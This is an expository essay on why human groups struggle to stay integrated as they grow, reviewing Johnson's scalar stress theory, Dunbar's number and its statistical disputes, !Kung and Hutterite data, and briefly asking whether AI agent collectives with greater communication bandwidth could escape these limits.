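# Scale limits on human group integration, and whether AI collectives escape them

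## What it means for a group to be integrated, and why size gets in the way

Human groups range from foraging camps of a few dozen people to states of more than a billion. Archaeologists, anthropologists and economists have long asked how the large ones hold together, since the methods that work in a small group stop working as groups grow much larger. The archaeologist Gregory Johnson's *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* gives an average population of 40 for the large dry-season camps of the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa. People in these camps decide by consensus, talking face to face until they agree. If each of the 40 speaks for one minute, without replies, the round takes 40 minutes. In a state of ten million people, the same round would take about 19 years, day and night.

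A polity is any politically independent group, from a village to an empire, as Kohler, Bird and Wolpert use the word in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*. Integration is the degree to which a group's members act as one unit, deciding jointly, depending on one another and having little conflict among themselves. These three features do not always occur together. The !Kung decide jointly, but people come and go. Over 28 days in 1964, the number present at the Dobe camp varied between 22 and 40. Countries in today's world economy depend on one another for many goods but decide rather little jointly.

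### Integration and size

A group can grow without becoming more integrated. In 1967 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro wrote, in a sentence Johnson quotes, that a society that grows significantly must elaborate its organization if it also "remains unified and integrated". A growing group can instead split, or keep its name and territory while its parts have less and less to do with one another.

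Integration can also increase faster than population. Johnson estimates that the population of the Susiana Plain in southwestern Iran rose by 33 per cent during the period when a state formed there. The number of people under administration more than doubled, as people who already lived on the plain came under a common authority. Foragers who gather into one large camp likewise enlarge the group that has to agree without adding anyone to the population.

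It is harder to establish whether growth tends to make a society less tightly integrated. In *Boundaries, scale, and internal organization*, Kowalewski, Blanton and colleagues proposed that larger systems have more permeable boundaries and less centralization. They tested the idea on archaeological surveys of the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, covering 1500 BC to AD 1520, and their model held under some conditions and failed under others. Because the results were mixed and centralization is only one way for a society to act as a unit, the study only weakly supports any general rule. It is still reason enough not to infer how integrated a society is from its population alone.

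Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, provides the longest series of population figures, tracking the world's largest polity over 12,000 years. The Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak. Egypt had about 0.9 million people when a single king first unified it some 5,100 years ago, the first Persian empire had 17 to 35 million, and China passed one billion by 1982. Carmel measures dependence separately, as "inseparability", the inability of persons or small subgroups to survive and reproduce entirely apart from their society. Carmel estimates that it was nearly complete from the first city-states onward, because no small group from a town of potters, weavers, clerks and soldiers would have all the skills needed to start again alone. This is an inference from the division of labour, since Carmel has no data on actual departures. These polities often collapsed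 quickly even though their members depended on one another, which Carmel takes as a sign that they were only partly integrated.

### Counting the possible pairs

The usual way to describe how growth affects a group is to count the possible links between its members. Each of n members can pair with n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) pairings. This counts every pair twice, so the number of different pairs, called the pair count, is n(n − 1)/2. A newcomer to a group of n adds n pairs, so each addition brings more new pairs than the last, and doubling a group's size roughly quadruples its pair count.

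The last column of the table adds the illustrative assumption that each pair of members keeps in touch by talking privately for ten minutes a week.

| Members | Possible pairs | Partners per member | Talking time per member per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 40 | 780 | 39 | 6.5 hours |
| 150 | 11,175 | 149 | about 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 166.5 hours |

Each person has only 168 hours in a week, and a town of 5,000 contains more than 12 million pairs of people. Granovetter (1976) gave this pair count in *Network sampling* to explain why sociologists cannot chart every tie in a group of more than a few hundred.

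The total number of pairs in a group rises with the square of membership, but the load on each member rises only in proportion to membership. This individual load is what takes up a person's time, and a general meeting does not reduce it. In a group of 1,000, each speaker can address everyone at once, so 1,000 turns can replace 499,500 private conversations, but each member still has to take in 999 contributions.

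The pair count is an upper limit, and no large society comes near it. Moffett (2019) argues that human societies depend on shared labels such as accent, clothing and hair style. A stranger with the right labels passes as a fellow member. On this account, a society can grow as far as its labels remain stable, even when it has far more members than any one person can know. Turchin, in *What Is Society?*, treats such markers as secondary. He thinks they matter because they help people cooperate, and cooperation becomes harder to establish and sustain as scale grows. Labels do seem to make it easy to tell who is a member. They help much less with joint decisions, since two strangers with the same accent can recognize each other as compatriots and still disagree about where to dig a canal.

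The n that matters may not be the number of people. Johnson took 23 societies from data the anthropologist Melvin Ember published in 1963 and compared the population of each one's largest political unit with its number of types of political official. The correlation was 0.83 on logarithmic scales, but −0.02 among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people. Ten cases are few, but the drop is large, and Johnson concluded that population may not be the best measure of scale. If each family or clan takes a single position, then n is the number of families or clans, and a group with many people may have few parties to a decision.

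### Fixed capacity, growing load

Bandwidth is the amount of information a member can send, receive or take in per unit of time. Some of its limits in people are physical. Dunbar (1995) observed that conversational groups are always limited in size and that hearing may be part of the reason, since people make out speech less accurately as background noise rises. Memory and judgement are also limited. Johnson draws on the psychologist George Miller, who estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory and reliably distinguish about seven levels of a single stimulus. The best-known estimate of how many lasting relationships a person can maintain is Dunbar's number, about 150.

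In the experiments that Johnson reviews, individuals and small groups perform better as demand rises, until it reaches these limits. Beyond them, errors increase and performance declines. Growth in a group's size raises the demand on each member but not the member's capacity. Someone who moves from a camp of 40 to a village of 1,000 has about 25 times as many possible partners, but the same hearing, memory and waking hours.

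In an earlier chapter in *Social Archeology* (Redman, Berman and colleagues, 1978), Johnson had calculated how much work integration takes. His model treats a group as a set of information sources, such as households or territories, with a channel between every two of them. The group must monitor each channel and coordinate the activities at its two ends. Johnson counts one unit of work for each of these tasks, so the total is twice the number of pairs. Six sources require 30 units of work, or 5 per source. Twelve require 132, or 11 per source, and twenty require 380, or 19 per source. He concedes that he has no way of comparing the two kinds of work and sets them equal for convenience, but different weights would only multiply every total by the same factor.

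Johnson's more important assumption is that every source remains fully integrated with every other, however many there are. Because integration is held constant, growth shows up only as extra work. Real groups can also neglect some channels, which reduces both their work and their integration. A group can therefore keep growing as its load rises, but it must choose between more work, looser ties and a new arrangement that needs fewer channels. Archaeologists call the strain that builds up in the meantime scalar stress.

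Kohler and colleagues make a related claim about whole societies. They use "collective computation" to mean how a group stores and shares information to reach decisions, and they hold that arrangements adequate for small and medium-sized societies cannot handle the communication loads of much larger ones. People's brains have not changed much over the past few thousand years, so polities must have grown from thousands of members to hundreds of millions largely through changes in how they divided the communication load and what they used to carry it.

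### From cells and societies to AI collectives

Biology has cases of much tighter integration. In a major evolutionary transition, formerly independent units become parts of a larger one, as single cells did in the ancestors of animals and solitary insects did in ant colonies. The review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adopts a definition of the resulting individual that resembles integration as defined above: interdependent parts that act in a coordinated way, with little conflict among them. The definition adds that the parts pursue common reproductive goals. Carmel hypothesizes that human society is undergoing such a transition, because the largest polity has grown about ten-million-fold and the number of occupations has risen from between two and four among early foragers to several thousand. Stearns (2007), in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary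 Transition*, asked whether humans have stopped in the middle. Carmel summarizes Stearns's doubt as one about divided loyalties: people in large, interdependent societies belong to many groups at once. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, finds the analogy with organisms suggestive and allows that human history may contain major transitions in a broad sense, but denies that societies have become new individuals. A new individual in the strict evolutionary sense has to reproduce, so that natural selection can act on it as a unit, whereas societies mostly spread or persist and seldom produce daughter societies. This is a strong objection to the evolutionary hypothesis but a weaker one to the idea that societies can become more integrated, because a group can decide jointly or keep the peace among its members without having offspring.

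*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* extends the question to a further transition that might involve artificial intelligence. A language model is a program that produces text, and its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, set by training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly and run as many instances as the hardware allows. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, so that it can use tools, keep notes and exchange messages over many steps. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. An AI collective consists of many AI agents that work or decide together, whether copies of one model or different models.

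The argument that AI collectives could integrate more tightly than any human society starts from the fact that agents copy and communicate far faster than people do. A group of agents still has as many pairs as a human group of the same size. If each of 1,000 agents sends one 300-word message to all the others, every agent has 299,700 words to read before the second round begins, about as much as three novels. A person would need about twenty hours to read that, while an agent may need only minutes if the text fits in its context window.

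With greater bandwidth, a group could grow larger, perhaps much larger, before its size became a burden. But its members could still want different things, even if they understood one another perfectly. Which limits on integration come from human bandwidth, and which would remain if that constraint were removed?

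## How many relationships one person can keep up

Dunbar's number, about 150, comes from research on the brains of monkeys and apes. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar arrived at it in the early 1990s while trying to explain why primates have larger brains than other animals. One kind of explanation was ecological, based on the intelligence needed to find scattered food. The other, now called the social brain hypothesis, was that an animal in a stable group needs a large brain to keep track of its relationships with the others.

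In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar tested whether the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, was related to group size or to ecological variables. Primates with a relatively larger neocortex lived in larger groups, but the ecological variables showed no such relation. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can monitor at once.

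### From primate brains to 150

A year later Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, used the same relation to predict a group size for people. He had data on 36 genera of primates. For each he took the mean size of its social groups and its neocortex ratio (CR), which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He chose the mean because primate groups at their largest are usually about to split. The line he fitted accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in group size (N), with both quantities as base-10 logarithms:

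log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log CR

The human brain in Dunbar's data has a volume of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres. The neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of that and the rest of the brain 245.3, a ratio of about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying that by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, which is the logarithm of about 148, and Dunbar reports 147.8.

Small changes in the ratio greatly change the predicted group size, because the equation raises the ratio to a power of more than three. A ratio 10 per cent higher would give a group of about 204. The human ratio is also well above that of any other primate, so the prediction extrapolates beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged this and called the exercise exploratory. He gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100.2 to 231.1. Other measures of brain size produced predictions from 107.6 to 248.6.

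Dunbar argued that relationships take time as well as brain capacity. Monkeys and apes maintain theirs by grooming, and species in larger groups spend more of the day on it. He calculated that people in groups of 148 would have to groom for 42 per cent of the day, whereas the highest figure for any primate species in his data was 18.9 per cent. He proposed that language evolved as a less time-consuming substitute, because a speaker can address several people at once and keep working while talking.

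### Villages, colonies and personal networks

Dunbar next looked for human groups of the predicted size. He studied foragers because he thought their way of life was the closest today to the conditions in which the human brain evolved, and he included shifting cultivators, whom he regarded as settled foragers. He compiled the sizes of three kinds of grouping from ethnographers' reports. Overnight camps averaged 37.7 people, villages and clans averaged 148.4, and tribes, which share a dialect or a territory, averaged 1,154.7.

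These figures are group sizes and don't measure how many relationships each person keeps up. The middle average comes from nine societies, with sizes from 90 to 221.5, and only four of the available figures came from nomadic foragers. Dunbar's test was also rather easy to pass, because he asked only whether some grouping of about the right size turns up regularly, and a society with several layers of grouping has several chances of including one. In his favour, the three size classes did not overlap, and the middle one varied least relative to its average.

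The Hutterites, a Christian group who live and farm communally in North America, are stronger evidence because they have a rule about size. According to Garrett Hardin, whom Dunbar cites, they regard 150 as the limit for a colony and split it in two at that size. They say that peer pressure no longer controls members' behavior in a much larger colony, and they would rather split than create a police force. A census of 51 colonies in one branch of the Hutterites found a mean of 106.9 members.

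The rule and the census are consistent. A colony that starts with 75 people, grows at a steady rate and splits at 150 has an average size of about 108 over the cycle. This makes 150 a maximum, whereas Dunbar's equation predicts a mean. The Hutterite mean is 107, which is just inside the interval around the predicted 148. The Hutterites' own reason for splitting concerns discipline, which may depend on people knowing one another but does not show how many relationships each person keeps up.

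Studies of personal networks come closer to that question. In a 1984 study, Peter Killworth and colleagues gave 40 people a list of 500 invented strangers around the world and asked which acquaintance could help pass a message to each. Participants named 134 different acquaintances on average. New names were still appearing slowly at the end, and the researchers estimated that the total would have levelled off at about 250.

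Later work found that such networks have layers, which researchers usually draw as nested circles of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, sorted by emotional closeness or frequency of contact. The innermost five give substantial support in times of need and are typically in touch weekly, while the circle of 15 corresponds to monthly contact. About 100 of the 150 belong only to the outermost ring, so the total depends heavily on where a researcher draws the line between a weak relationship and an acquaintance. Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts*, includes only what he calls quality relationships and allows that people know the names of up to 1,500 others.

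Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, counts 23 studies of personal networks and whole communities that confirm a figure of about 150. Their median sample is 5,457 people and the largest is 61 million. Large samples make an average precise, but a Christmas card list, a telephone log and a village census still measure different things. Dunbar also notes that the number varies considerably between individuals with age, gender, personality and circumstances. Even if 150 is the right average, it is a poor guide to how many relationships a particular person can keep up.

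Recent studies support the existence of a limit better than they support its exact value. *Preferentiality and bandwidth drive tie activity in online and offline ego networks* (Adel, Bhuria and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 sets of online messages and 16 sets of sensor data on who was near whom in places such as schools, hospitals and offices. The chance of being someone's next contact rose with the number of past contacts and then flattened out in all three contexts studied (online, face to face and mere presence in the same place). If people favoured their most frequent contacts without limit, the chance would have kept rising in proportion. Adel, Bhuria and colleagues interpret the flattening as a sign that people have finite bandwidth for distributing their attention, though it is not direct evidence for or against a limit of 150.

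The evidence on layers is also less independent than it looks. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) reports circles like Dunbar's in an email archive, but only after rescaling the contact frequencies so that the fifth most frequent correspondent marks the edge of the inner circle. The rescaling more or less guarantees that the inner circle fits, so only the outer circles test the pattern. In *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 906 people about how they divide their energy between the circles and found wide differences. But they had first told participants what the circles were and how large they should be, so the survey could not show whether people's networks have those sizes. *Social Physics* (2026), a review of the wider field, seems about right in describing the sizes and universality of the layers as still debated and the scarcity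 of time, attention and brain capacity as well established.

### The dispute over the primate equation

*'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021) repeats the original derivation with more species and newer methods. It uses two families of methods that allow for the fact that related species are not fully independent observations, partly because they inherited the same traits. The Bayesian models gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, with 95 per cent intervals running from 4 to 520. The generalized least-squares models gave 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind concluded that the method cannot yield any one number.

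Dunbar objected within days to the use of ordinary least squares, which fits the line that minimises the errors in group size and treats the brain measurements as exact. When those measurements also contain errors, the line comes out too flat. This matters most at the far end of the graph, where humans are, because the line predicts too small a group there. He recommended reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both variables and which he had already used in 1993. He reported that, on the same dataset, least squares gives a group size of 71 and reduced major axis regression gives 158.

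The Stockholm researchers answered in The Conversation that his method over-corrects, and that they had also reached their conclusion by other methods. They then applied the approach he recommended to their own data and got 289.8 for all primates and 404.1 for monkeys and apes alone. They offered these figures as further examples of how unstable the procedure is, not as new limits on human groups.

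In a longer reply, Dunbar, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, argued that primates fall into four grades, clusters of species that each follow a steeper line than the one through all the data. For the grade containing apes and humans, he obtained 152.2. The main estimates are these:

| Source | Method and data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1993 | reduced major axis, 36 genera | 147.8 | 100.2–231.1 |
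| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian, neocortex and rest of brain entered separately | 69.2 | 3.8–292.0 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian, neocortex ratio | 108.6 | 4.6–520.0 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | generalized least squares, neocortex and rest of brain entered separately | 16.4 | 2.1–127.7 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | generalized least squares, neocortex ratio | 42.0 | 5.2–336.3 |
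| The Conversation | reduced major axis, all primates | 289.8 | 226.0–371.6 |
| The Conversation | reduced major axis, monkeys and apes | 404.1 | 300.6–543.3 |
| Dunbar, longer reply | reduced major axis, all primates | 132.0 | none given |
| Dunbar, longer reply | least squares, apes and humans only | 152.2 | 100.0–227.5 |

Dunbar has a point that a fitted line can come out too flat. But the reduced major axis produces a steeper slope whatever causes the scatter, including real differences between species in food or predators, so it can make the line too steep. The figure of 152.2 appears to come from a line fitted to data that include humans, which makes its agreement with human data less impressive. Dunbar's equation for apes alone gives about 140 for a ratio of 4.1, which is still close to 150, but it is fitted to only four genera: gibbons, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees. The critics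 also object that he sorted species into grades without regard to their evolutionary relationships.

The width of the intervals matters more than the choice between 140 and 290. For the least-squares line through all his data, Dunbar gives a central estimate of 82.4 with two intervals around it, 56.2 to 121.6 and 25.7 to 245.5. He calls the narrow one the prediction interval and argues that Lindenfors and colleagues should have used that kind, but statisticians normally give that name to the wide one. The narrow interval shows how uncertain the average is for species with a given neocortex ratio. The wide one shows where a single further species is likely to fall, so it is the relevant one for humans. The 1993 interval is proportionally about as narrow as the narrow one here, and it probably understated the uncertainty for the same reason.

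This follows an older argument about whether group size drove the growth of primate brains. Some analyses have found that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Dunbar replies that these analyses test what limits brain size, whereas he is asking what limits group size. This is a fair reply, because brain size could limit group size whatever caused brains to grow. By his count, brain size predicts group size in all but five of more than 50 published analyses, though Lindenfors and colleagues point out that most replications have used the same brain data.

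We therefore cannot conclude from the primate data that the human figure is 150 rather than 70 or 300. Lindenfors and colleagues also claim that humans have no hard cognitive limit on sociality, but this does not follow from wide intervals, which leave open whether a limit exists. Dunbar is right that measuring people directly is the better test. His 24 human samples average about 154, with a range of 72 to 250. This is decent evidence for a typical size of around one or two hundred, provided his mix of networks and communities can be treated as samples of the same thing.

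### Relationships, communities and decisions

It is not obvious that one should accept Dunbar's number. People use it for three different claims: a limit on one person's relationships, on the size of a community, and on the size of a group that can decide together. The difference matters whenever someone uses the number to judge another kind of group, as researchers now do with groups of AI agents.

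Counting only the people in a forager's camp greatly understates how many people the forager knows. A !Kung camp holds about 40 people, so a limit of 150 relationships cannot be what keeps it small. Dunbar attributes the size of camps largely to the food supply, which changes with the seasons. For up to three months a year, people from several camps gather at a permanent waterhole, so a person's acquaintances extend well beyond the people in camp on a given night.

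A tribe is far too large for every member to keep up a relationship with every other. In a tribe of 1,155 people, someone who kept up 150 relationships within it would know only about 13 per cent of the others. Tribes of this size still exist, with dialect serving as the kind of shared label that Moffett describes. Dunbar read the ethnographies similarly, noting that beyond the clan or village, people seemed to know others less as named individuals and more as "us" or "them". The head counts do not show how many relationships a particular forager had or how far those relationships extended.

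A limit on relationships limits a community's size only if the community depends on everyone knowing everyone. The Hutterites come close to this, because they rely on peer pressure and refuse to have police. The anthropologist Anthony Forge thought 150 was also a threshold for village cultivators in New Guinea, because ties of blood and marriage could not hold a larger settlement together. He argued that larger settlements stayed stable only with formal roles. In both cases the limit applies to one way of keeping order, and a group can exceed it by adopting another. In *Dunbar's Number* (2011), Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon similarly objected that Dunbar's argument leaves out the practices and institutions people use to make up for limited capacity.

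Two commentaries on a later article of Dunbar's also question how far cognition limits group size. In *What human trust networks reveal about cognitive mechanisms of group cohesion*, Acedo-Carmona and Gomila draw on their fieldwork in northern Ghana and Mexico, where they mapped whom people personally trusted and how far they cooperated with people they did not. People cooperated more with those outside their personal trust where a few individuals, each trusted by a clique, also trusted one another. A few such links can connect many cliques, and Acedo-Carmona and Gomila see nothing in this structure that sets a maximum group size. They add that scarcity in Ghana had encouraged different ethnic groups to cooperate, so cohesion may depend on environmental pressures as well as cognitive capacity. Papadopoulos, Andrews and Michlich (2025) reject the assumptions that large stable groups would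 always be beneficial and that cognitive or behavioural incapacity is the main obstacle to them.

A limit on relationships does not establish how many people can decide together. The !Kung make joint decisions in their camps, but Dunbar's tribes are defined by dialect and territory, which doesn't require them to decide anything jointly. Keeping up a relationship can take only an occasional visit, while a joint decision requires everyone to attend to the same question and accept the same answer. Groups that decide together unaided seem to run into trouble far below 150 people, and Johnson puts the threshold at about six. In *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*, Burgess and Dunbar (2024) studied the groups of strangers who form to edit an article and found peaks in group size at about four people for a regular team and about eight where contention was greatest.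 The smaller figure is close to Dunbar's earlier finding from a university refectory, where a conversation held on average 3.4 people, counting the speaker and those who were really listening.

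## Scalar stress, or why disputes grow faster than membership

Anthropologists had noticed well before Johnson that people in villages and camps quarrel more as their group grows. Roy Rappaport, who studied ritual among a New Guinea people in *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968), called this the "irritation coefficient". Johnson called it scalar stress and tied it to the number of units that must agree. Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, credits both men with linking group size to the strains of communication, and Johnson with turning the idea into a theory of decision-making. According to that theory, people who must reach consensus face to face agree less often and quarrel more when they have to exchange more information than they can handle.

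### Experiments with small groups

Johnson started from experiments in which groups of two to about twenty people solved problems together. Leaders emerged most often in groups of six. In leaderless groups of more than six, members agreed less and were less satisfied with the group's performance. Below six, decisions improved with each added member, and leaderless groups sometimes did better than groups with a leader.

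Alberti's review of this literature suggests why adding members helps a group at first and then hurts it. A larger group is more likely to include someone who knows what the problem requires. But it is also more likely to include someone uncooperative, and its members tend to form sub-groups and complain of competition and disunity. Only some of these difficulties involve limits on how much information people can handle.

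Johnson admits that it is much easier to ask why the change should come at six than to answer. Drawing on Miller's figure of about seven items, he suggests that following everyone else exceeds what one person can process. He illustrates this with a performance curve in which the communication load is the number of pairs in the group, and the group's capacity is 15 links, the number of pairs among six people. Performance equals load divided by capacity up to that limit, and capacity divided by load above it. Four members have 6 links and score 6/15, or 0.40. Six members score 1.00. Ten members have 45 links and score 15/45, or 0.33.

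On this curve, a group of ten decides nearly as well as a group of four, so a group can exceed the threshold without its decisions becoming much worse. Johnson concluded that the largest workable group size depends on how poor a decision members will accept, which varies with the task.

The curve cannot explain the threshold, however, because Johnson chose a capacity of 15 to make the curve peak at six. Another problem is that the limit is supposed to lie in the individual, but 15 is the number of links in the whole group, and each of the six members has only five. The figure makes sense if each member also has to follow the dealings between all the others. People around one table may do that, but people in a large village can hardly do so.

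Johnson had already derived the figure of six in his 1978 chapter for Redman and colleagues, using a model of when adding a coordinator would save a group work. With five information sources, the total work is 20 units with or without a coordinator. With six, a coordinator reduces it from 30 to 27. But this result depends on his assumption that every kind of work takes the same effort. If dealing with the coordinator took 50% more effort, the saving would begin at eight sources. The agreement between the model and the experiments is therefore weaker support for six than it appears.

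In 1976 the sociologists Mayhew and Levinger reached almost the same number without assuming that groups respond to strain. In their model, members of a face-to-face group interact at random, and each can process only a limited amount of information. The larger the group, the more likely some members are to dominate the interaction. With the most probable values for the limits, this happens at about seven members. Johnson thought their model complemented his and that both processes could operate at once. If so, a leader may emerge by chance in a group of six or seven, and the experiments on leadership are weak evidence of strain. The decline in agreement and satisfaction is better evidence for Johnson's account.

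### Disputes in !Kung camps

Foragers who decide by consensus live in groups far larger than six, which seems to contradict the theory. Johnson responded by counting the parties to a camp's decisions instead of its people. He used John Yellen's records of who lived with whom among the !Kung and Richard Lee's records of how often they quarrelled.

In Yellen's data, a rainy-season camp averaged 15 people in about three nuclear families. A large dry-season camp averaged 40 people in three or four extended families, each made up of an average of three nuclear families with adjacent huts. A nuclear family had about two adults. No group at any level had more than six parts.

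Johnson called these parts basal units, meaning the smallest units that act as one party in a group's decisions, such as an adult, a family or a clan. If the members of each extended family settle on a common position, a camp of 40 people has only three or four parties that must agree. Johnson called this nested arrangement a sequential hierarchy.

Johnson used Lee's figures to test the idea. Camps such as Dobe and Mahopa, with 40 to 60 people, had three or four serious disputes a year. /Xai/xai, with 100 to 150 people, had about one every two weeks. People most often accused one another of sharing meat or exchanging gifts improperly, or of laziness or stinginess. Johnson treated each dispute as a failure to reach consensus. One dispute every two weeks makes 26 a year, which is 8.67 times three and 6.50 times four. He averaged the two to get a ratio of 1:7.59.

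He then calculated the ratio each way of counting would predict if disputes rose in proportion to the number of pairs. If the units are individual people, a camp of 40 has 780 pairs and a camp of 100 has 4,950, or 6.35 times as many. At the upper ends of the ranges, 60 people have 1,770 pairs and 150 have 11,175, or 6.31 times as many. The two ratios average 6.33.

For extended families, Johnson first divided each population by the average family size, 11.43. A camp of 40 then has 3.5 families with 4.4 pairs between them, and a camp of 100 has 8.7 families with 33.5 pairs. The ratio is 7.61. The upper ends of the ranges give 5.2 and 13.1 families, with 10.9 and 79.2 pairs and a ratio of 7.27. The average is 7.44, within 2 per cent of the observed figure, while the prediction from individuals is 17 per cent too low. The other measures fall in between:

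| Unit counted | Units in a camp of 40 | Units in a camp of 100 | Average predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended families | 3.5 | 8.7 | 1:7.44 |
| Nuclear families | 11.7 | 29.2 | 1:6.56 |
| Separate huts (a nuclear family or one person) | 13.5 | 33.8 | 1:6.50 |
| Adults, at 71% of the population | 28.4 | 71.0 | 1:6.37 |
| All people | 40 | 100 | 1:6.33 |

Johnson also tried the number of units without converting it to pairs. That predicts only 2.5 times as many disputes, which is 67 per cent too low. He concluded that dispute frequency depends on scalar stress, that stress rises much faster than the number of units, and that basal units are the best measure of scale. (He called the increase exponential, which overstates how fast the pair count rises.)

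Johnson also calculated how large a camp with smaller basal units could grow before it was under as much strain as /Xai/xai, where about 11 extended families among 125 people formed 54 pairs. A camp of nuclear families reaches 54 pairs at about 40 people, and a camp of separate adults at about 15. Extended families do appear in Yellen's camps of 35 to 45 people, and camps of about 15 consist of nuclear families. The match is suggestive, but it rests on only two dry-season camps and implies a breaking point nearer to eleven units than six.

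### How much the !Kung figures can show

The figures support the claim that disputes grew faster than membership. Even if the small camps had 40 people and the large one 150, the large camp had 3.75 times as many people but at least 6.5 times as many disputes. The gap is wide, although this is only one comparison and /Xai/xai may have differed from the other places in its food supply or its residents.

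It is much less clear that extended families are the right unit to count. The predictions run from about 6.3 to 7.5, and the observed ratio could be anything from 6.50 to 8.67. The prediction for nuclear families also falls inside that observed range, and the prediction for individual people is only just below it.

The measures give similar predictions because they all start from the same populations. Johnson paired 40 people with 100 and 60 with 150, so the larger camp has 2.5 times as many units, whatever the unit. If the formula were n², every measure would give 2.5 squared, or 6.25. The predictions differ only because of the "− 1" in n(n − 1)/2, which matters more when n is small. Extended families give the highest prediction because they are the largest units, so each camp has the fewest of them.

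A bigger problem is how to pair the camp sizes. Lee gave ranges, and the low end of the small-camp range doesn't necessarily go with the low end of the large-camp range. If the camps had 60 and 100 people, the predicted ratio is 2.8 if we count people and about 3 if we count families. If they had 40 and 150, the predictions are about 14 and 18. Uncertainty about camp sizes therefore shifts the predicted ratio by many times the difference Johnson wanted to detect.

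The family size is also uncertain. Johnson took it from seven extended families in two dry-season camps at Dobe and applied it to /Xai/xai by division. Any average family size from 8 to 15 people predicts a ratio between about 7.0 and 8.0, well within the observed range. This makes the uncertainty less important, but it also means that a close match with 7.59 was easy to get and gives his argument little support.

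Reports of Lee's observations also differ. Dunbar (2022), in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, reports a serious dispute every three or four months in the smaller groups of 30 to 50 people, and disputes every two or three weeks at the large waterholes. Disputes were therefore about 4.3 to 8.7 times as frequent at the waterholes. For camps of 40 and 125, the middles of the two ranges, counting pairs of people predicts a ratio of about 10, and counting pairs of extended families predicts about 12. Both predictions are too high, though the one based on individuals is closer. Disputes still seem to grow faster than membership, but perhaps more slowly than the number of pairs.

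A simpler explanation of the pattern needs no limit on communication. If every pair of people has the same small chance of falling out in a given year, disputes will rise with the number of pairs, even if everyone has ample time and memory. Johnson's figures imply roughly one serious dispute a year for every 350 pairs in a small camp of 50 people, and one for every 300 pairs in the large camp of 125. So each pair may have quarrelled about as often in both places. Overload, Johnson's explanation, could produce the same totals, and the dispute counts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

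The dispute calculation doesn't fit well with the performance curve either. A camp of 40 has 3.5 extended families, which is below the threshold of six, and scores 0.29 on the curve. A camp of 100 has 8.7 families and scores 0.45. By the curve, then, the larger camp should decide better and have fewer disputes. At the upper ends of the ranges, the curve does favour the smaller camp, by 0.73 to 0.19. Johnson's dispute ratios avoid this problem because they leave out the threshold and assume that strain increases with every added unit.

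### Homicide in larger samples

Dunbar's study provides a broader test, using homicide as the measure of strain. In his main sample of 25 small-scale societies, he compared the percentage of adult deaths that were violent with the usual size of the living group. Among hunter-gatherers, homicide rose linearly with group size. Because a percentage of deaths is a rate per person, this linear rise does not imply a slower increase than Johnson's. If doubling the group doubles the rate, the number of killings quadruples, roughly as the number of pairs does.

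This is better evidence than two classes of !Kung camp, but it compares different societies rather than following one group as it grows. The figures also combine killings within communities with killings between them, and larger groups may fight their neighbours more. Dunbar argues that combining them is justified because the two kinds of violence are closely correlated and killings within communities are more common.

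Among cultivators in permanent villages, he found no such increase. Their homicide rates varied but stayed below a ceiling, which he associates with the adoption of institutions for managing tension. Disputes therefore do not seem to rise at a fixed rate with group size in every kind of society. Some villages without strong remedies for disputes do seem to behave as Johnson expected. The Siuai of Bougainville told Douglas Oliver that a village had to split when it exceeded nine households, mainly because of quarrelling. They gave the limit in households, as one would expect if households were the basal units.

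### A critical size from the Hutterites

Archaeologists can often estimate how many people lived in a settlement but seldom how many parties took part in its decisions. Alberti therefore tried to express Johnson's theory in terms of population size. He used Olsen's records of two Hutterite branches. The data consist of 297 colony sizes, 96 at the time of a split and 201 afterwards. Alberti treated colonies as under critical scalar stress at the point of splitting and free of it just afterwards.

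He fitted a logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome from a measurement:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −18.636 + 0.147 × colony size

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of critical stress. Each additional member raises those odds by about 16 per cent. The probability of critical stress reaches 0.50 at 127 people (95 per cent confidence interval 122 to 132) and 0.99 at 158 (147 to 170). The model classifies 98 per cent of cases correctly, although the table that reports this covers only 197 of the cases.

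These results are precise, but they probably don't measure when a colony comes under strain. In Alberti's data, colonies averaged about 167 people when they split and 84 afterwards, almost exactly half. A method that looks for the boundary between colonies before and after a split will place it near the midpoint, about 125. The data leave out the years in between, when colonies of 130 or 150 people were growing and had not split.

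The same records show that the two figures have little to do with when colonies split. Only three of the 96 colonies split with fewer than 127 members. Fifty-eight grew past 158, a size at which the model puts the probability of critical stress at 99 per cent, before they split. Strain could build up for years before a colony divides, but Alberti has no measure of strain apart from the split itself. Estimating a critical size would require following colonies year by year and counting those that reached a given size and stayed together.

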